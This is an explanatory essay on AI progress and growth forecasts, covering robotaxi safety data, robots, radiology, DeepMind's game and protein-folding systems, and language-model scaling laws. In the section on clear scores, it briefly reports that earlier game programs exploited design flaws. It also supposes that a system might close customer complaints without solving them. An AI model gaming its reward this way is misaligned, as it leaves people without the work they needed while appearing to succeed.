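The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result was less favourable in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact figure of 68%, but only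 a very large error in the data would reverse a threefold difference.

In November, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued rides on city streets. At the end of the month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

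### Why the last part was slow

Driverless cars were delayed by odd situations, such as patrol cars holding back traffic beside a closed lane. Each kind is rare, but there are a great many kinds. As a simple model, suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each of which turns up once in 10 million miles. A car that can handle none of them will meet one every 1,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers fix each kind for good once any car in the fleet has met it. After 10 million miles, the fleet will have met about 63 percent of the kinds, and a car will meet an unfamiliar one every 2,700 miles. After 30 million miles, it will meet one only every 20,000 miles. If every unfamiliar situation caused an injury crash, the fleet would need about 56 million miles to match the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's comparison.

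Real roads are harder than this model suggests, because some situations are far rarer than others and a fix for one can cause trouble elsewhere. A 50-mile demonstration drive is therefore almost no evidence that a car is ready. Image contests were a misleading guide to the difficulty because they counted every picture equally. An error rate of about 2 percent left little to gain in a contest, but that last 2 percent may account for most of the danger in driving.

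Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its true death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so in 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to go that far. Waymo's fleet reached roughly that total in mid-2026. Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so good evidence about them comes sooner.

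### Robots

Automation of physical work other than driving is at an earlier stage, though it has changed quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Tasks that look trivial to a person can be hard for a robot, so a high average score wouldn't mean that a robot could run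 a household.

Real robots have improved at a similar pace. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. The success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

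Speed and cost are further from what practical use requires. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each one completed. A worker paid $20 an hour would cost $10 for that time. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that if the pace of improvement since September lasts another year, the best system will finish nine in ten of these tasks, in three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data is too little to tell which projection is better.

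Google DeepMind takes a different approach in Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that in proof-of-concept tests at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid sorted loose metal brackets into containers with 96 percent success. That success rate is impressive for loose parts on a working production line, but a robot handling 1,000 brackets in a shift would leave about 40 failures for somebody to fix.

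Commercial plans for humanoid robots are still modest. The warehouse operator GXO, which has well over 100,000 employees, aims to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Experts quoted in *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (The Star, 2026) doubt that humanoids will bring the efficiency gains their makers promise.

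### What caused the delays

Self-driving cars were delayed mostly because they could not yet drive well enough on their own. Arizona welcomed them from 2015 and placed few requirements on the companies testing them, but Waymo's first taxi service there still had people behind the wheel when it opened in 2018. The company could have removed them earlier if the cars had been ready. The explanation is less clear-cut in radiology, where narrow models read some kinds of scan very well but are no help with others.

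The harm a system's errors can cause determines how capable it must be. Machines make more than 90 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, where a mistake usually means a post wrongly stays up or comes down, but a mistake by a self-driving car can kill someone. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023 a car from Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

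Regulators also add delay, partly because errors can do so much harm. For software that helps a doctor, the FDA asks makers to show that it performs as well as tools already on sale. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, including proof that it will reject scans it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products cleared to work alone, and only for adults who have no earlier diagnosis and whose pictures are sharp. A developer that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so hospitals tend to have older models than laboratories do.

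Permission to use a system does not settle who pays when it fails. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, because one software fault could harm many patients. The maker of IDx-DR avoids this problem by accepting liability itself. Waymo is in an easier position than a company that sells software to hospitals, because it runs its own fleet and can decide for itself whether to bear the risk. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* uses the liability problem to argue against Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, who says AI could replace a great many radiologists now.

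Software that read scans perfectly would still leave much of a radiologist's job undone. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If software did all the reading and took none of their time, the same staff could handle at most 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56 times, as many cases. The remaining tasks would then limit output, an example of the weak links that Charles Jones describes. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. For someone who spends 90 percent of the day reading, the limit would be ten times as many cases, so automation threatens that kind of job much more.

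Extra capacity need not mean fewer jobs either. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a Vancouver hospital found that its radiologists became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. Results came back faster, so doctors ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent, slightly more than the capacity radiologists would gain in the 2012 example if reading images took no time. Taxi driving is different because driving is nearly the whole job. Somebody still has to clean and charge the cars, but a company can give that work to a few people at a depot.

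### Wrong or early

The evidence against the forecasts is strongest for radiology employment. Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed, and demand for radiologists has risen, although his advice implied that it would collapse. Students who took that advice in 2016 missed a well-paid career, and if more had taken it, hospitals would now be even shorter of staff. Mousa argues that better models alone won't remove several of the obstacles, such as malpractice risk and the need to talk to patients, but she accepts that a sharp rise in capability could change the outcome.

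Driving fits the view that forecasters were early. Engineers promised a car that could carry passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel, sceptics doubted it, and several cities now have thousands of such rides a day. The Swedish screening results also make Hinton's narrower claim about image analysis look more plausible. But calling a forecast early can excuse almost any failure unless the forecaster gives a new date. For radiology, a fair test would be whether regulators let software report common scans without a doctor, and whether hospitals then hire fewer radiologists per thousand scans.

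Being early matters a great deal for a forecast of growth within a decade or two. Thirteen years passed between DARPA's city race and the first public taxi service without drivers, and Waymo took another six to reach its present size. If most physical and professional work took that long to automate, a laboratory success today would have little effect on output before the 2040s. Forecasts of epochal growth in the 2030s therefore depend on capable AI shortening these delays as well as performing the tasks. The recent robot results are some evidence that development can go faster when a general model already has many of the necessary skills. They are much weaker evidence about approval, insurance or the time needed to build and install millions of machines.

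## Games and protein folding: learning to beat experts at one task

A program can safely learn a video game by losing thousands of times, which isn't possible for a self-driving car learning to avoid crashes. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, used this kind of practice to build programs that beat human experts at some Atari video games in 2013 and at the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. In 2020 it won by a wide margin in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Each trained system could do only one kind of task, but the learning method behind the game programs carried over from one game to the next with few changes, which matters more for economic forecasts than the games themselves.

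### Atari

A program learning a game gets only a score, which may change long after the move responsible, whereas ImageNet supplied the right answer for every training picture. TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s, learned backgammon from wins and losses against itself and became as good as the best players, but the same approach did worse at chess, Go and draughts. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to try a wide range of positions.

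Mnih's group at DeepMind chose seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A small convolutional network took in the last four frames of the screen, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output a number, called a value, for each joystick action. The value estimates how many points the player will score after taking that action, with later points counting for less.

The program improves these estimates by comparing each one with what happens next. After an action, it adds the points just gained to the value of the best action on the new screen, slightly reduced because those points are further off. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards this total. As a formula, the update rule is

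*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* on screen *s*, *r* is the points gained, *s′* is the next screen, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The discount *γ* is a number just below 1, and *α* sets how far each update moves the value. Suppose firing has a value of 5. The program fires, gains 1 point, and reaches a screen where the best action has a value of 8. If *γ* is 0.9, the new total is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If *α* is 0.1, the value of firing moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 8.2, to 5.32.

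Repeating the update passes credit back to earlier actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked just before the torpedo hit, and then fell back. The network estimates the values because a table of them would need a row for every possible screen. Its loss is the square of the difference in the brackets, and backpropagation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

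Earlier work had shown that this combination could make the estimates grow without limit. Successive frames are nearly identical, and every change to the network also changes which screens come up next. Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. The program began by moving entirely at random, and after the first million frames it still made a tenth of its moves at random so that it would keep trying new options.

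The network beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and beat a human expert on three. In the last column below, 0 percent is the score from random play and 100 percent is the expert's score.

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's network | Human expert | Network relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
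| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The network did worst at games that require long-term planning. In 2015 DeepMind extended the work to 49 games, using the same network design and settings for each. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that it beat earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's level on over half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Performance fell sharply without experience replay.

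DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a separate network for each one. Each network needed about 38 days of play, while the human tester practised for about two hours. People start with an advantage because they already know things like how a ball bounces.

This approach failed on four games until 2020. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player has to explore a long way before scoring, so random moves almost never earn a point to learn from. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar screens and a controller that learned when to explore and how far ahead to look. The program beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Average scores had risen over the previous eight years, but results on the hardest twentieth of the games had barely improved. Another program with a higher average than Agent57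 scored 0.03 percent of the human level on those hardest games.

### AlphaGo and tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives nearly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The same calculation for chess, with about 35 legal moves at each turn and 80 turns, gives about 10¹²³. Chess programs search many moves ahead and judge the resulting positions using features that experts designed, but nobody had found a good way to judge Go positions.

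Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used neural networks to choose moves and evaluate positions. A policy network trained on 30 million positions from human games predicted the expert's next move 57 percent of the time, against 44 percent for the best earlier program. A copy of it then improved by playing against older versions of itself. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position. At first it memorised whole games, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, almost eliminated the gap between its training and test errors.

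AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, a result that experts had thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which explores a branching set of possible futures. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a simpler version with a single network that both suggests moves and estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program takes these steps:

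1. It starts at the current position and follows the most promising move at each turn until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. It runs the network on that position, which gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the winner.
3. It goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count, and includes the new estimate in each move's average value.
4. It repeats this 1,600 times, in about 0.4 seconds, and then favours the move with the most visits.

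"Most promising" means the highest total of *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*). *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is its visit count, *N* is the visit count for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and *N* is 100, a favourite with a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 79 visits scores 0.575. A move with a value of 0.45, a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits scores 0.65, so the search tries it next. The second term shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the search keeps returning to the move only if its results are good.

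### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero began with random parameters and the rules of Go, and learned only by self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop in which the program plays both sides, using tree search for every move. It saves each position along with the search's preferences and the eventual winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

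(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result *z* and the predicted result *v*. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities *p* match the search's probabilities *π*, and the third discourages large parameters *θ*. If the network gave a move a 20 percent chance and the search spent 60 percent of its visits on it, training raises the network's probability towards 60 percent. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

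The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. On a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with search. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 3,739, so it would usually have beaten AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. This result alone doesn't show how much learning without human games helped, because the network had changed too. It used residual blocks like those in the 2015 ImageNet winner, and it combined AlphaGo's two networks into one. In separate tests, each change raised the program's rating by about 600 points.

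AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. It started from human games, used hand-designed features, and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

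AlphaGo Zero therefore did not need human games, and copying them was a worse goal than winning. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that programs that learn by trial and error can far outdo those that depend on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer previously unknown variations. This gives growth forecasters an example of a system that surpassed human experts at its task.

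Go might still have been a special case, as many people had thought backgammon was. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The researchers removed a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and used the same settings for all three games, except the amount of random exploration. A separate copy learned each game. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

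Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed, so the margin may overstate AlphaZero's advantage. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, the equivalent of one chip running for more than two years. A general method and a great deal of computing power had replaced decades of chess expertise, much as they had replaced designed features in image recognition.

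### AlphaFold 2 and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 scientists had determined about 100,000 unique shapes but knew billions of amino acid sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for 50 years.

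Since 1994 researchers have measured progress with CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest, CASP14. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The measure leaves out the worst-predicted 5 percent of each protein. On 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

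Another measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives credit for each part of the backbone that lies close to its true position. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 over 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Its total in the official ranking was 244.0, and the runner-up's was 92.1. The ranking adds up how far each entry stood above the average entrant, so these totals don't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.6 times as accurate. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two thirds of its predictions were comparable in quality to experiments. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the entries, call the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

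AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had built up over decades, rather than by playing games. For each new protein, it also searches databases for related sequences from other species. *Starting at Go* explains that two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. If one becomes bulkier, a change in the other may keep the fit. Related sequences therefore contain clues about which parts of the chain end up close together. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structure of a related protein, if there is one.

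The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each table updates the other through 48 blocks of layers. Some steps work on triangles of amino acids, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A final module places the atoms in space, and the network feeds its answer back in to refine it. Jumper's team also used a trained model to predict about 350,000 more structures and added the high-confidence predictions to the training data.

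AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that general methods and computing power are enough, because its designers built knowledge of geometry and biology into the network. They also found in tests that many separate components contributed to its accuracy. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, much less hardware than the thousands of chips used for AlphaZero. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

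AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Its training favours the structure most likely to appear in the archive, so it usually predicts only one shape for a protein that switches between shapes. It is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of protein. It also does not place metal ions or drug molecules, although its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, attempts this. Neither system predicts whether a drug will help a patient.

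### Effects on research and medicine

AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute of computing to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. Before its release, only 35 percent of human proteins matched any entry in the structure archive, and many of those entries covered just a fragment of the protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. DeepMind and a European institute now offer more than 200 million predictions in a free database. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes that the database includes sets of predictions for the proteins of 48 organisms. DeepMind counted more than three million users by late 2025, though a user may have looked up only one protein. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold 2.

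Research output is a better measure of AlphaFold's effect than users or prizes. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may adopt new tools sooner, so some of that difference may not be due to AlphaFold. But an increase is plausible, because a predicted shape helps experimenters interpret X-ray and electron-microscope data. As in radiology, specialists seem to have had more work as the software improved.

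A drug developer needs more than a protein's structure. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, and finding the structure of its target takes one of them. Making that step instant would save about 8 percent of the time. Most of the other 11 years would still go to chemistry, safety tests and trials in people, which are weak links in Charles Jones's sense.

Other companies use AI both to choose targets and to design drugs. The drug that has gone furthest, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, came from the company's own platform, Pharma.AI (中财网, *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地*, 2026), not from AlphaFold. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and it blocks a protein called TNIK (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first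 dose had been given in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (AI that produces new designs).

The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients will know who is taking which. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) gives the main measure as the yearly decline in the amount of air a patient can breathe out. In an earlier 12-week trial with 71 patients, that amount rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain much of the gap.

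The first dose in Phase 3 provides no new evidence that rentosertib works, so analysts cited by 中财网 seem too generous in believing that starting the trial greatly reduces the uncertainty about the drug. Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, did well in Phase 2 but failed in Phase 3 in 2023. Even if rentosertib succeeds, one drug can't show that AI raises the success rate. Rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

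### Do these methods need fixed rules and a clear score?

Critics object that these successes come from problems with clear rules and scoring, which most paid work lacks. Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaGo Zero, acknowledge part of this. They list the knowledge they supplied, including the legal moves, the exact result of each move and the way to score a finished game. They describe the method as most directly suited to games with one winner and one loser in which both players can see everything. This kind of tree search depends on knowing what each move will lead to, and a manager choosing a supplier does not know what each choice will lead to.

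Defenders reply that many valuable tasks can be scored even if nobody usually keeps score. A warehouse can measure delivery times, and a factory can measure its energy use. Silver and colleagues point out that algorithms much like those first developed for games had already worked in robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers software can check.

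The Atari results count against the claim about fixed rules. The network received no rules and learned what its actions did by trying them. But it needed a game that it could restart without limit, and few workplaces offer anything similar unless somebody builds a simulator. Montezuma's Revenge had both a simulator and a clear score, but these programs still failed at it for years because points came rarely. Researchers had to invent an additional reward to make progress.

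A clear score can still reward the wrong behavior. To keep training stable, Mnih's team counted every gain as one point, so the network got the same reward for a small prize as for a large one. They also mention earlier programs that exploited design flaws in several of the games. This does little harm in a game, but a company that trained a system to close customer complaints quickly might get one that closes them without solving anything.

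AlphaFold 2 extends the range of suitable problems further, to one without a usable set of rules. Simulating the physics of folding is too slow for most proteins, so the system was trained on about 100,000 known protein structures, with a precise measure of error. The method may suit other scientific problems with large archives of reliable results, but such archives are expensive, and this one took thousands of laboratories several decades to fill.

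Drug development also has a clear score, since a trial can measure how well patients breathe, but each result takes much longer to get. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while the rentosertib trial needs 320 patients and a year of treatment to test a single molecule. Faster computers can't shorten that year. A model that reliably predicted trial results would help, but training one would take many more completed trials, including the failures that companies often keep private.

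## Language models and scaling laws

AlphaGo Zero needed a game it could play millions of times, and AlphaFold 2 needed protein structures that scientists had collected over decades. Language models need only text, so researchers can train them on almost anything people have written. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that the error in these models' predictions falls along a smooth curve as the models, their datasets and the computing power used to train them grow. Many people who expect AI to transform the economy regard that curve as their best evidence that progress will continue.

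### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She cracked two eggs into the", it might assign 50 percent to "bowl", 30 percent to "pan" and almost nothing to "river". The model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that token was "bowl" and 1.2 if it was "pan". For a token assigned a probability of 1 percent, the loss would be 4.6. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens.

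Researchers often report perplexity instead of the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. To write text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Predicting well how a text continues can require many skills. Being able to add times helps a model continue "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at". Knowledge of grammar, geography or contract law helps with other sentences. Programmers don't have to choose which of these the model learns, so a single training objective covers much of what people do with words.

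### The Transformer

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and carried forward a running summary. Details from early in a passage tended to fade. Each step also needed the result of the one before, which left much of a graphics chip idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer. This design replaced the running summary with attention, an operation that lets each token draw information directly from other tokens.

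Take a model that has to continue "The dog slept because it". By itself, "it" carries little information. An attention layer multiplies the numbers that represent each token by learned weights to produce three new lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer then updates "it" in three steps:

1. It compares the query for "it" with the key for every token so far by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the scores are 3 for "dog", 1 each for "slept" and "it", and 0 each for "The" and "because".
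2. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 100 percent. "Dog" gets about 73 percent, "slept" and "it" about 10 percent each, and the other two words about 4 percent each.
3. It averages the tokens' values using these percentages as weights, then adds the average to the numbers for "it", which now contain a good deal of information about the dog.

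For all tokens at once, the calculation is

Attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and softmax is the second step. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that one token takes nearly all the weight. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so programmers don't have to write rules about pronouns. A Transformer runs many of these operations in parallel in each layer and stacks the layers. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 96 layers with 96 attention operations in each.

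This design suits graphics chips because the whole training text is known in advance. The network can process every position at the same time, as long as each token draws only on the ones before it. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 predictions in one pass. However, doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. The first large Transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German.

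### The first scaling laws and GPT-3

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of standard datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Within each field the error followed a power law, so every doubling of the data cut it by the same percentage. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, which correspond to cuts of between 5 and 22 percent. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't increase the percentage cut from each doubling.

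Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, carried out a more thorough study of language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When data was plentiful, the loss for a model with *N* parameters followed

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. Similar laws applied to data and training compute. When each compute budget was used optimally, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. Some of these trends held as scale increased more than a millionfold. For a given size, the network's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference.

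OpenAI then built GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The most surprising finding in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt has three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 will usually translate the fourth. Its parameters do not change while it does this. Earlier systems typically needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

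With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved about half. GPT-3 solved only about a quarter of four-digit additions. On trivia questions, its accuracy was 64 percent without examples and 71 percent with them. For someone forecasting economic growth, these scores matter less than having one model that can attempt many jobs from written instructions.

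### Chinchilla and its formula

The 2020 study recommended using most of any extra compute to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, laboratories should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that this was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model's size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters to make full use of the text and larger ones used up the budget before they had been trained on enough of it. As the budget rose, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

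The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. The OpenAI group used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Many of the OpenAI group's models were also very small.

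To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its training used the same amount of compute as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run than Gopher.

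Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The second is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of training on a limited amount of text. For Chinchilla, *N* is 7 × 10¹⁰ and *D* is 1.4 × 10¹², which gives

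1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

This is a perplexity of about 7. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The same formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its parameter term is only 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, and its total predicted loss is 1.99.

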